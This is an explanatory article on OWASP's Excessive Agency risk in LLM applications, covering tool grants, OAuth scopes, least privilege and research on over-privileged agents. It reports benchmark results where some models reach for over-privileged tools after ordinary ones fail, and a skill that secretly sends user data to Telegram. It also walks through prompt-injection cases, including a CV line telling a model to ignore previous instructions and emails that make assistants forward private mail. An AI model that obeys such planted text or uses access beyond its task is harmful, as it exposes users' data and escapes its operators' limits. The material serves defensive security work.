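# Excessive Permissions and Excessive Autonomy in LLM Applications: The OWASP Categories and Confused-Deputy Attacks

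## Tools, credentials and instructions in an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and acts on what the model returns. Many of these applications now read mailboxes, query databases, issue refunds or delete files instead of only displaying an answer. Developers can give an application more power than its job requires, so that a bad output from the model leads to a damaging action. OWASP, a software-security foundation, calls this vulnerability Excessive Agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists both deliberate manipulation and a poorly performing model among the triggers, so the damage can happen without an attacker. A related danger is the confused-deputy attack, in which someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program that has that authority to do it for them.

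OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) is a non-profit that publishes free guidance for people who build and defend software. Each of its "Top 10" lists ranks the most serious risks in one kind of software and explains how to reduce them. Following the guidance is voluntary. The list for LLM applications began in 2023 as a community effort, according to OWASP (2024), and the current edition dates from August 2026. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes determined 75% of that edition's ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents determined the rest; earlier editions relied on expert consensus alone. A high rank therefore mostly reflects practitioners' concerns and is not a measure of how often the risk occurs. Excessive Agency now ranks third, up from sixth.

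### One request through a mail assistant

Suppose a company builds an assistant for its employees' email, and an employee types: "What did the supplier write about Thursday's delivery?" The model has never seen the mailbox, so the developer offers it a tool, meaning a function that the model can ask the application to run. (OWASP's text calls tools "extensions".) A tool definition consists of a name, such as search_mail, a description of what the function does and when to use it, and a list of the arguments it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange that follows into five steps. In the mail assistant they look like this:

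1. The application sends the model the developer's instructions, the tool definitions and the employee's question.
2. The model returns a tool call instead of an answer: the name search_mail, with the supplier's name and the word "Thursday" as arguments.
3. The application reads the call and runs its own code, which connects to the mail server, presents a stored credential and fetches two matching messages.
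4. The application sends the model a second request, which contains everything from the first plus the tool call and the text of the two messages.
5. The model returns an answer for the employee, or another tool call, in which case the loop goes round again.

An LLM application in which the model chooses the tools in this way, usually over several steps, is an agent.

The model has no password and no direct access to the mail server. It can only produce text, which has consequences because the application's code acts on it in step 3. That code or the mail server therefore has to enforce any firm limit on the assistant. Step 4 matters because it puts the supplier's messages, which someone outside the company wrote, into the same input as the developer's instructions.

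OpenAI's interface has a "strict mode" which ensures that a tool call's arguments fit the format the developer declared, so that a date field contains a date. It doesn't check whether the call is appropriate, so a well-formed call to forward the whole inbox to a stranger would still pass.

### Three decisions for the developer

The developer or the user decides which tools an agent can call, which credentials those tools use, and which calls run without anyone checking them. These decisions make up the agent's grant, which is everything it is allowed to do. OWASP's three root causes of Excessive Agency are excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, and each results from getting the corresponding decision wrong.

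Developers tend to pick up a ready-made package of tools rather than choose each one, so an application that only needs to search email may also get functions for sending and deleting it. OpenAI's guide suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because models choose more accurately from a short list. It also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If a customer has already selected an order in a menu, the model should not have to pass an order number to the refund function, because the application's code can supply it. OpenAI recommends this for reliability, but it also limits the model's power, because the model can no longer choose which order to refund.

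An application can run a tool call as soon as it arrives or hold it at an approval gate until a person or a separate check approves it. The simplest code has no gate. In one of OpenAI's samples, the branch for sending email passes the recipient and the text, both written by the model, straight to the sending function. Code samples leave out a lot for brevity, so it would be unfair to read this one as a recommended design. But a developer who copies it has decided, perhaps without noticing, to let the model's calls run unchecked.

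A good decision on one of these choices can make up for a bad one on another. If the developer leaves a send function in the package by mistake, a read-only credential will still stop the message at the mail server.

### What a credential allows

A credential is data that a program presents to another system to show whose authority it is acting on. The credential determines what the mail server permits, however narrow the tool's interface to the model is.

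In the crudest arrangement, the employee shares their username and password with the assistant. The mail server then cannot distinguish the assistant from the employee, so the assistant can do whatever the employee can, including deleting messages and changing the forwarding rules.

OAuth, a widely used protocol for delegating access, avoids most of this. The employee logs in on the mail service's own page and approves one or more scopes, named permissions such as "read messages" or "send messages". The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the application stores and attaches to each request. The application never receives the password. If the token carries only a read scope, the service refuses to send a message, even if the model outputs an instruction to send one and the application's code tries to carry it out. OWASP recommends OAuth, with the minimum scope the task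 requires, for tools that act on behalf of a user. However, the service's designers decide how narrow the scopes are, and a read scope commonly gives access to the entire mailbox, even if the employee asked about only one supplier.

A service account belongs to the application, not to a person. The developer sets it up once, and every employee's request reaches the mail server under that one identity. This is convenient, but the account needs access to the mailbox of everyone who might ask a question, and only the application's code keeps one employee from reading another's mail. OWASP gives the example of a tool that should read the current user's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to all users' files. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, adds that machine accounts and API keys (secret strings that identify a program to a service) may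 lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session, which makes misuse more likely if nobody manages them carefully.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

The standards for judging such arrangements predate LLMs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. Two of them recur throughout OWASP's advice.

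Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Because their reasoning does not depend on an attacker, the principle applies equally to a model that misreads a request and to one that a stranger has manipulated. Under least privilege, the mail assistant would have only a search tool and a read scope.

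Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object against the rules on who may do what, not just to check the user at login. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have been withdrawn since. OWASP applies the principle to agents and recommends that the downstream system, here the mail server, validate each request that a tool makes. Developers should not rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. An application needs a narrow policy as well as complete mediation, because a mail server could check every request against a policy that permits far too much, and even a narrow policy does little if some requests bypass the check.

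Saltzer and Schroeder noted that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Agents make this difficult. A mail server can use an OAuth token to verify that a request comes from an application acting for a particular employee, but it cannot determine whether the model produced the tool call because of the employee's words or because of an email the model had just read.

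### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour against the developer's intent. The term dates from 2022. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* points out that the input need not be visible to humans, as long as the model processes it.

In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its rules and approve a refund. In indirect prompt injection the attacker has no access to the application and plants instructions in something the model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The mail assistant is exposed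 in the same way, since anyone who knows an employee's address can put text into step 4 of the loop. OWASP gives the example of an email that leads a mail assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

It is hard to establish how often this happens outside demonstrations. Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's 2026 list even though the incident data contained few cases. According to Help Net Security, OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect", meaning that organisations work so hard to block these attacks that few successes reach the public databases. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if the underlying risk were smaller. Microsoft (2025), however, describes indirect prompt injection as one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it. Such reports are good evidence that the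 attack works on real products, but weaker evidence of how much harm it has caused.

### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form. If the program pastes the fragment directly into a query, the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command.

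An LLM has no equivalent of that separation. As David C explains, the model works on one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all those before it. An application can label some text as the developer's instructions and other text as a tool's output, and a model can be trained to give those labels weight. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model may not follow them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer the source of a passage from how it sounds more than from its label, so a model can mistake text in a web page for the user's if it sounds like something a user would write. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security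 boundary.

A defence that works nearly all the time could be good enough against accidents, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that if the separation holds only with some probability, an attacker can find the exceptions with an optimiser, a program that searches automatically for inputs that succeed. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a mechanism that prevents mistakes, but that somebody can deliberately bypass, has little value as protection.

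Researchers may yet find a firmer way to separate instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this among the open research problems, qualified by "if attainable", and argues that even success would leave a gap. Data can do harm without containing any instruction. Suppose the employee asks an assistant with access to the company's bank to pay the supplier's latest invoice, but the invoice is a forgery showing the attacker's account number. The model follows only the employee's instructions, yet the money goes to the attacker because the model uses the false number as an argument in a legitimate tool call.

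The damage a manipulated model can do therefore depends heavily on the tools and permissions it has been given. David C suggests that developers assume an attacker could do anything that direct access to the tools would allow. If the mail assistant has one search function, a read-only token and no way to send data out, a malicious email can distort the answer the employee sees. If the assistant also has a send function that runs unchecked, the same email can make it send the employee's correspondence outside the company. If the tools use a shared service account, it may be able to send colleagues' correspondence as well.

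## What OWASP means by Excessive Agency

Excessive Agency is a fault in the application around the model, not in the model. OWASP's 2025 edition defines it as a weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The August 2026 edition seems to keep this wording almost unchanged, judging by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and a guide from Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for LLM applications.

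OWASP's definition applies "regardless" of why the model malfunctions, so a reviewer can decide whether an application has the vulnerability without knowing the cause. A mail summariser that can empty a mailbox without asking the user is vulnerable from the day it ships, even if the model behaves well for a year. A better model produces bad output less often, but the application can still delete the mail when it does.

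OWASP judges whether agency is excessive by what the application is intended to do. A program that only summarises mail doesn't need a send function, but one that answers mail does. Developers therefore have to decide what an application is for before they can apply the definition. This is easy for a summariser but much harder for a general-purpose assistant, because almost any function might be useful to some user.

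### Triggers

OWASP calls the causes of a bad output "triggers" and sorts them into two groups, the first of which involves no attacker. A model may hallucinate, or present false information as fact, because the developer or user wrote a poor prompt or because the model performs badly. For example, an instruction to "keep the inbox tidy" doesn't specify whether to delete emails, so the model may delete some.

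The second group is prompt injection. The injected instructions may come from a malicious user, a compromised tool or, where several agents work together, a compromised peer agent. The last two are possible because the application feeds the output of tools and other agents into the model's next input. Suppose a mail assistant also uses a translation tool, and an attacker takes over the translation service. The service has no access to the mailbox, but it can return instructions instead of a translation, and the model may respond by calling the mail tool. Similarly, an agent that only browses the web can pass a web page's instructions on to an agent that holds mail credentials.

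### Root causes

A trigger does damage only if the application lets the resulting output do so. OWASP traces this vulnerability to one or more of three root causes.

Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools can do things the application does not need. The extra functions often come with a ready-made package, but OWASP also describes a tool that developers tried out, replaced with something better and never disconnected. A tool can also be too open-ended, such as one that should run a single operating-system command but does not block others.

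A tool has excessive permissions when its credential lets it do more on a connected system than the application needs. The account may have rights the tool never uses, or the tool may connect through a shared, privileged account when it should act as the individual user.

Excessive autonomy means that the application fails to "independently verify and approve high-impact actions". Asking the same model whether it is sure is not an independent check, because the malicious email is still in its input.

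The damage requires both the model's mistake and the surplus function, so OWASP's choice of words makes most sense as a judgement about what a developer can fix. Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth argues in an article by the security company ReversingLabs that nobody can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but its permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic.

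### The mailbox scenario

OWASP illustrates all three root causes with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send them. Instructions in a malicious email can therefore make the model forward sensitive information from the inbox to the attacker.

OWASP gives three ways to avoid this, joined by "and/or":

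- use a tool that can only read mail, which removes the excessive functionality;
- connect to the mail service with a read-only OAuth scope, which removes the excessive permissions;
- make the user review every draft and press "send" themselves, which removes the excessive autonomy.

With the first of these measures, the model has no send function to call. With the second, the mail service rejects the application's call. With the third, a user who asked only for a summary sees a draft addressed to a stranger. The malicious email still arrives in all three cases, and the model is no better at recognising it.

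A little set notation shows why any one of the fixes is enough. The model that follows is not OWASP's; it is an illustration added here. Take all the actions an LLM could possibly request, and let

- F be the actions that some tool offers,
- P be the actions that the credential permits,
- H be the actions that an approval gate holds.

An action runs unchecked only if it belongs to both F and P and does not belong to H. The exposed set is therefore

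(F ∩ P) \ H

where ∩ keeps what two sets have in common and \ removes the members of the set that follows it. Suppose that the assistant's credential happens to allow deletion as well as reading and sending. The scenario and its three fixes then look like this:

| Version of the assistant | F | P | H | Exposed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | read, send | read, send, delete | none | read, send |
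| Read-only tool | read | read, send, delete | none | read |
| Read-only scope | read, send | read | none | read |
| User sends every draft | read, send | read, send, delete | send | read |

Each fix removes "send" from the last column in a different way. Deletion never appears there because no tool offers it, although the credential would allow it. If a plugin update adds a delete function, deletion becomes an exposed action even if the credential has not changed.

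Applying more than one fix is safer even when one would be enough, because any of them can fail. Updates add functions, administrators issue broader tokens, and users approve things without reading them. An assistant with a read-only tool and a read-only scope is still safe from the forwarding attack if only one of them fails. The benefit is smaller if one mistake can undo both, such as an installation script that adds the send function and requests the wider scope.

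The formula assumes that every gate is perfect, but a held action is harmless only if the person or program at the gate would refuse it. It also treats "send" as one action, although the recipient and the content matter. A mail service that accepts only recipients inside the company permits a much smaller set of actions than one that accepts any address. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary of the new edition, notes that if the tool doesn't run in the requesting user's context, the attacker could send mail as any user. P then contains the same action once for each employee.

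The formula gives the actions that can run unchecked, but to decide which are excessive, somebody still has to compare them with what the application needs. If the assistant's job includes sending mail to outsiders, the developer cannot remove sending from F or P altogether, which rules out the simple form of two of OWASP's three fixes.

### Prevention and damage limitation

OWASP lists eight measures that it says can prevent Excessive Agency. Most of them shrink F or P or enlarge H:

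| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Offer the agent only the tools it needs | shrinks F |
| Keep only the necessary functions in each tool | shrinks F |
| Replace open-ended tools with specific ones | shrinks F |
| Give each tool's identity the minimum permissions | shrinks P |
| Run each tool in the individual user's context | shrinks P |
| Require a person to approve high-impact actions | enlarges H |
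| Check every request in the downstream system | enforces P |
| Sanitise the model's inputs and outputs | makes bad outputs rarer or catches some of them |

The third measure can make the biggest difference for the least effort. OWASP gives the example of an application that needs to write its output to a file. If the developer gives it a tool for running shell commands, F contains everything the command line can do, whereas a purpose-built file-writing tool limits F to one action.

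OWASP uses "sanitising" to mean ordinary secure-coding practice, with particular emphasis on cleaning up what goes into the model. This is sensible, but unlike the other mitigations it works mainly on the triggers, and OWASP's definition of Excessive Agency applies regardless of the trigger. A summariser with an unneeded send function still has Excessive Agency even if a good input filter makes that function less likely to be exploited.

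OWASP puts logging and rate limiting in a separate group of measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency" but can limit the damage. Logging doesn't block any of the exposed actions, but it lets the operator find out afterwards what happened. Rate limiting caps the number of actions in a given period, which gives whoever is monitoring the system more time to notice a problem.

A rate limit helps most when the harm grows with the number of actions. In the 2023 version of the mailbox scenario, from the entry's first edition, *LLM08*, the attacker makes the assistant send spam, and a cap of ten messages an hour would prevent nearly all the harm. In the 2025 version, the attacker wants the user's private information, and one message containing a password may be enough. OWASP kept its advice to limit the sending rate, which helps much less against the newer attack, though a cap would still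 slow an attacker who wanted thousands of messages forwarded one by one.

### The boundary with Improper Output Handling

Developers could easily confuse Excessive Agency with Improper Output Handling, another entry on the list, because both concern what happens to the model's output once it leaves the model. OWASP distinguishes them by saying that Improper Output Handling is about applications that do not examine the model's output closely enough. The sentence that makes this distinction still uses that entry's older name, Insecure Output Handling.

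Improper Output Handling occurs when an application passes the model's text to another component without validating or cleaning it. Suppose the mail assistant shows its summary on a web page, and the summary contains code copied from a malicious email. If the application inserts the summary unchanged, the user's browser may run the code. The remedy is to escape the text, converting it so that the browser displays it instead of executing it. In the forwarding attack, the model outputs a well-formed call to a function that the developer offered, with a valid address and ordinary text as arguments. Escaping would not stop this attack, because the problem is that the application can carry out the call at all.

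One way to tell excessive agency from poor output handling is to ask whether the danger would remain if the application had cleaned and validated every output for the component that receives it. If it would, the application has too much agency. The test gives no clear answer for open-ended tools. Suppose a tool that should run one command passes the model's text to the command line, and another command runs. The application failed to filter the output, but OWASP classifies this case as excessive functionality. A developer can reasonably fix it by filtering the text or by replacing the tool.

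The two faults can also produce the same loss. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), another security company's summary, the new edition extends Improper Output Handling to programs that automatically fetch external resources mentioned in the model's output. Suppose a summary contains the address of an image on the attacker's server, with some of the user's private correspondence written into that address. A mail client that loads images automatically would send the correspondence to the attacker when it requests the image. The summariser needs no send function for this, so the data could leak even if the developer had limited the exposed tool calls to "read".

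Respan reports that the 2026 edition also separates Excessive Agency from Misinformation, which covers wrong output, and from Prompt Injection, which covers validation of the model's input. A single incident can still involve several entries. If a model reports a security flaw that doesn't exist and an agent shuts down a server in response, the false report falls under Misinformation and the unchecked shutdown falls under Excessive Agency.

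### From LLM08 to LLM03

OWASP labels each entry with its rank, so the label changes with the rank. Excessive Agency was LLM08 in 2023, became LLM06:2025 in the November 2024 edition and is LLM03:2026 in the edition OWASP (2026) released on 3 August. Citations need the year, because LLM06 alone could now mean Unbounded Consumption, the entry on runaway costs and resource use.

The definition has changed less than the label. The 2023 entry, *LLM08*, listed the same three root causes and applied regardless of what caused the malfunction. It already covered attacks, since its triggers included malicious plugins and direct and indirect prompt injection as well as hallucination. The 2025 edition added "manipulated" to the phrase "unexpected/ambiguous outputs" and compromised peer agents to the triggers.

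The 2025 edition calls for human approval of high-impact actions only, whereas the 2023 entry called for approval of all actions. Taken literally, the 2023 remedy would have required a person to approve every mailbox search, even though the entry defined excessive autonomy as a failure to check high-impact actions. The 2025 wording fits that definition better but leaves the developer to decide which actions are high-impact.

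Excessive Agency also absorbed part of Insecure Plugin Design, a separate category in the 2023 list that OWASP later dropped. According to Respan, Excessive Agency took over what a tool is allowed to do, and the Supply Chain entry took over where the tool came from.

Citadelo found that the recommended measures changed little between 2025 and 2026, but Respan's summary includes one more specific requirement. Trusted code should hold the credentials, and privileged calls should pass through a deterministic policy engine, which applies fixed rules and rechecks each call's arguments at execution. This looks like a stricter version of the complete mediation OWASP already recommended. The new edition also refers readers to a separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), introduced the previous December.

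### How much the 2026 ranking shows

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first edition came out and that 2026 was the first time there was enough data to influence the result. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built programs called classifiers to read each record and assign it to a category. About 14% of the records had too little detail to sort, and the 2026 ranking used the other 6,639.

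The project leads gave the practitioners' vote more weight than the incident data because the list is a consensus product and, they reasoned, one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of people. Incidents carry a quarter of the weight, which they considered enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely. For example, voters put Misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incident count, and it ended up seventh, two places higher than before.

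Published accounts conflict on how closely the vote and the data agreed on Excessive Agency. Invicti describes it as the entry on which the two "agree most clearly". Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, uses nearly the same words in a statement that OWASP (2026) printed in its September announcement, and Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that the two agreed. But Invicti also calls Sensitive Information Disclosure the one entry with full agreement. Citadelo attributes a similar view to OWASP, that this entry is the only place near the top where the two fully agree.

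These statements are compatible if the vote and the incidents both pushed Excessive Agency up the list, but not to exactly the same position. This is probably the safest reading, and Respan's account supports it by describing the two as pointing in the same direction. None of these accounts gives the entry's rank in the vote alone or in the incident count alone, so the size of any gap is unknown. Invicti also mistakenly calls this the biggest climb on the list. Excessive Agency rose three places, while Unbounded Consumption rose four.

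Even close agreement between the votes and the incident data would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because practitioners read about the same incidents that end up in the databases, so their votes aren't independent confirmation. Vulnerability databases are also a poor measure of harm, since they include flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them. And an incident count doesn't show how many agents ran without trouble, so it could rise because agents became more dangerous or because there were many more of them. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, also speaking to ReversingLabs, attributes the entry's rise to the spread of agents with memory, tools and permissions, which fits either explanation.

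The categories also overlap. The mailbox attack is a prompt injection that succeeds because of excessive agency, so it could reasonably count as either. If the classifiers gave each record a single label, some of the difference between the two entries' counts would depend on how they labeled such cases. This might partly explain prompt injection's low count, which OWASP attributes to the work of defenders.

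Some practitioners doubt the emphasis on limiting agency. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", aimed at the right things. He argues that a system can find and repair its own security gaps only if it is free to act, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh on every run. He would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

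His argument has some force against approval gates, which slow an agent down and which people may come to treat as a formality. It has much less force against the other two remedies. A developer can remove the send function from a summariser without having to predict the model's behaviour, and the summariser can still do its work. Fast feedback also helps little in the mailbox scenario, because the attacker has already received the mail by the time anyone detects the failure.

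## Excessive permissions and excessive functions

It is easy to see that a mail summariser doesn't need to send mail. Larger agents can have dozens of functions and permissions, and a developer needs a more systematic way to find the surplus. For a given task, the excess is what the agent's grant allows minus what the task needs:

excess = granted operations \ needed operations

An operation here means an action on a particular object, such as reading one table in a database.

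### Two worked examples

OWASP describes an application that recommends products to customers and may only need to read a database table called "products". Suppose the database also has tables for customers and orders, and the application's account can SELECT (read), INSERT (add), UPDATE (change) and DELETE (remove) rows in all three tables. The account then has 12 rights, 11 more than the application needs.

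| What the account can do | Rights | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| All four operations on all three tables | 12 | 11 |
| All four operations on "products" | 4 | 3 |
| Read all three tables | 3 | 2 |
| Read "products" | 1 | 0 |

An account that can only read data can still leak every customer's details if it can read all three tables, though developers often treat read-only access as the safe choice. The number of excess permissions is also a poor guide to how much harm they could do. Read access to all three tables includes fewer excess permissions than full control of "products", but a company might prefer a vandalised catalogue, which it can restore from a backup, to a leak of customer data.

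OWASP's document-store example shows a different kind of excess. A tool meant to read the current user's documents connects through an account that can read everyone's. Suppose there are 200 employees with 500 private documents each. The account can read all 100,000 documents, but a request from one employee needs at most 500, so the account can read at least 99,500 more than it needs to. Making the account read-only would not help, because the excess permissions are all read permissions. If the tool takes the employee's name from the model's output and that name is wrong, the tool will open another employee's documents.

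How much access is excessive depends on how narrowly one defines the task. If the employee wants a summary of one contract, access to even their own other 499 documents is excessive. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) judges excess for each request, and counts a sensitive action as over-privileged if the user's request does not authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. An employee who says "use anything in my folder" has authorised the agent to open their tax return, but the agent doesn't need it to write a party invitation. In another case, an agent might need a colleague's inbox to answer a question, although the person asking has no right to share it.

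Developers can also test for excessive permissions. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) tests the permissions requested in the rule files that coding agents read. It removes one permission, reruns the task in a restricted environment and checks whether the result still passes the task's functional tests. If it does, the task did not need that permission.

This method could mislead if two permissions can replace each other, because each would look unnecessary even though the task needs one of them. There may also be no single smallest grant. Suppose one calendar scope lets an agent read all of a user's calendars, and another lets it read and edit just one. Either is enough to look up Friday's appointments, but each allows something the other does not. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines how far the scopes in a real catalogue can be ordered from narrower to broader.

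### Functions and the permissions behind them

Excessive functionality and excessive permissions are fixed in different places, often by different people. If the recommender's tool offers an unneeded delete function, a developer edits the list of tools. If the tool has no delete function but its database account can still delete products, a database administrator changes the account. Until then, the delete permission is unused, but it becomes usable if the tool's code has a flaw, a developer connects another tool to the same account, or somebody steals the credential.

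An open-ended tool removes the protection that a narrow list of functions provides. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists four built-in tools in Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. The first three read, write and edit a file at a given path. The fourth, bash, takes any text and runs it as an operating-system command. Even if a developer restricted the writing tool to one project folder, the model could write elsewhere with a shell command. Unless something also filters the commands, the remaining limit is the credential, which here means the operating-system account that runs them and any keys that account can reach.

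The same applies to a tool that runs any SQL query the model writes. With the 12-right account, this tool exposes all 12 rights, while a product-lookup tool exposes one. With an account that can only read "products", both tools expose one right.

Some open-ended tools don't even require a login. Many agents get their tools from separate programs, called servers, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers reachable from the internet, found 687 instances of tools advertising shell execution with no authentication, across a pool of 640 servers. Anyone who could reach such a server could run commands on it without going through an agent.

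### Why grants grow

A developer can only request the permissions that a service offers, and these are often coarse. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, counted 81 API methods in Google's cloud storage service but only five permission scopes. An application that needs one method must therefore accept whatever else that method's scope includes. *OAuthHub* (2026) found that 50 of 62 apps from Google's Workspace marketplace requested more data access than they needed. The researchers had no source code and inferred each app's needs from its description, so some judgements may be wrong. These were ordinary OAuth apps, which suggests that agents have inherited the problem.

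Finer scopes would only partly solve the problem of excessive permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope covers a type of action, such as starting a bank transfer, while a user's task implies a particular transfer with an amount and a recipient. Services define scopes before users decide on specific payments, so they cannot write a scope for each one.

Ready-made tools come with more capabilities than the task needs, like the send function in the summariser's mail plugin. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a tool for Salesforce, the sales software, that can retrieve any record when the task requires only one type. If an agent loads several such tools, an attacker who manipulates the agent gains their combined capabilities.

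Permissions also accumulate over time. According to *MCP-38*, servers request additional scopes for new features but keep those scopes after the features are removed. Tools left over from development similarly stay connected because nobody removes them. Unlike a missing permission, which causes an error that someone will probably fix the same day, a surplus permission causes no symptoms until something goes wrong.

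Shared service accounts save the work of connecting each employee separately, but they create the excessive permissions shown in the document-store example. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, asserts that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to agents' flexibility, which makes them valuable and tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Developers who don't know what an agent will be asked to do have an obvious reason to allow for every possible request.

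### How much excess researchers have found

Zhu and colleagues checked connectors, the ready-made links between a chatbot and services such as Gmail. They listed the actions that each connector offered in ChatGPT or Claude, worked out the smallest set of scopes that would support those actions, and compared the number of methods allowed. Six of the nine configurations they report asked for too much:

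| Connector | Methods allowed by requested scopes | Methods allowed by smallest sufficient scopes | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 19 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 3 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, advertised only reading but requested permission to modify and delete emails. The excess permissions in Claude's file-storage connector came from an optional scope. These findings are from late 2025, and either company may have changed its connectors since. They also understate the excess for most requests, because the comparison is with everything the connector can do, and answering a question about one email doesn't require all 32 methods.

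Wu and colleagues studied skills, which are packages of instructions and optional scripts that teach an agent a kind of task. One skill, called "deep-work", is supposed to track a user's working sessions and draw a chart, but it also has the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with the computer's identifying details and command history. The team downloaded 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable packages. Their system searched each skill for suspicious actions, generated user requests that would trigger them, and compared runs with and without each action. It found excessive actions in 6,590 skills, or just under 10%. From a manual check of 300 of these, the researchers estimated that about 94% of the findings were correct.

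Of the 6,590 skills with confirmed excess actions, 5,541 had excess actions that came from written instructions and 1,498 had ones that came from code; some had both. A review that scans only scripts would therefore miss most of these skills. Wu and colleagues call the problem prevalent, which seems fair for a marketplace of this size, though about nine in ten skills overall showed no confirmed excess.

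*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 41% required no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* found that 380 of 414 audited servers (92%) lacked OAuth. The two samples differ, but in both, most servers had no OAuth and so no OAuth scopes to narrow. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found network functions in 1,438 and system functions in 1,237. The applications may need all of these functions, so the counts don't show how many are excessive.

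A model can also use more power than it needs when its permissions let it choose between tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it alone. To change an employee's manager, for instance, the model can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the company database. The ordinary tools can fail at first with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The benchmark counts how often a model uses a powerful tool within five turns while it still has an ordinary one it hasn't tried.

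Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. The behaviour became more common after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The researchers suggest that errors lower the model's confidence in the weaker tools. Whatever the reason, a brief outage could lead an agent to use powerful tools that it normally avoids.

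Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce it. On most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had each failed once. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use minimum permissions. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, almost half the tasks were not completed that way, and a manipulated model could ignore the labels. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend labels as a low-overhead addition to enforcement, not a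 replacement for it.

### Narrowing a grant step by step

In the document-store example, a developer can reduce the excess in stages.

Developers should first narrow the tool by replacing any function that runs arbitrary queries or edits files with one that returns a single document to the current user. The application should take the user's identity from the login session, not from the model's output. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends limiting a call's arguments and the data it returns, so the tool might also redact bank details before passing the document to the model.

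Next, the developer narrows the credential to match, with a read-only scope or, in a database, a read permission on one table.

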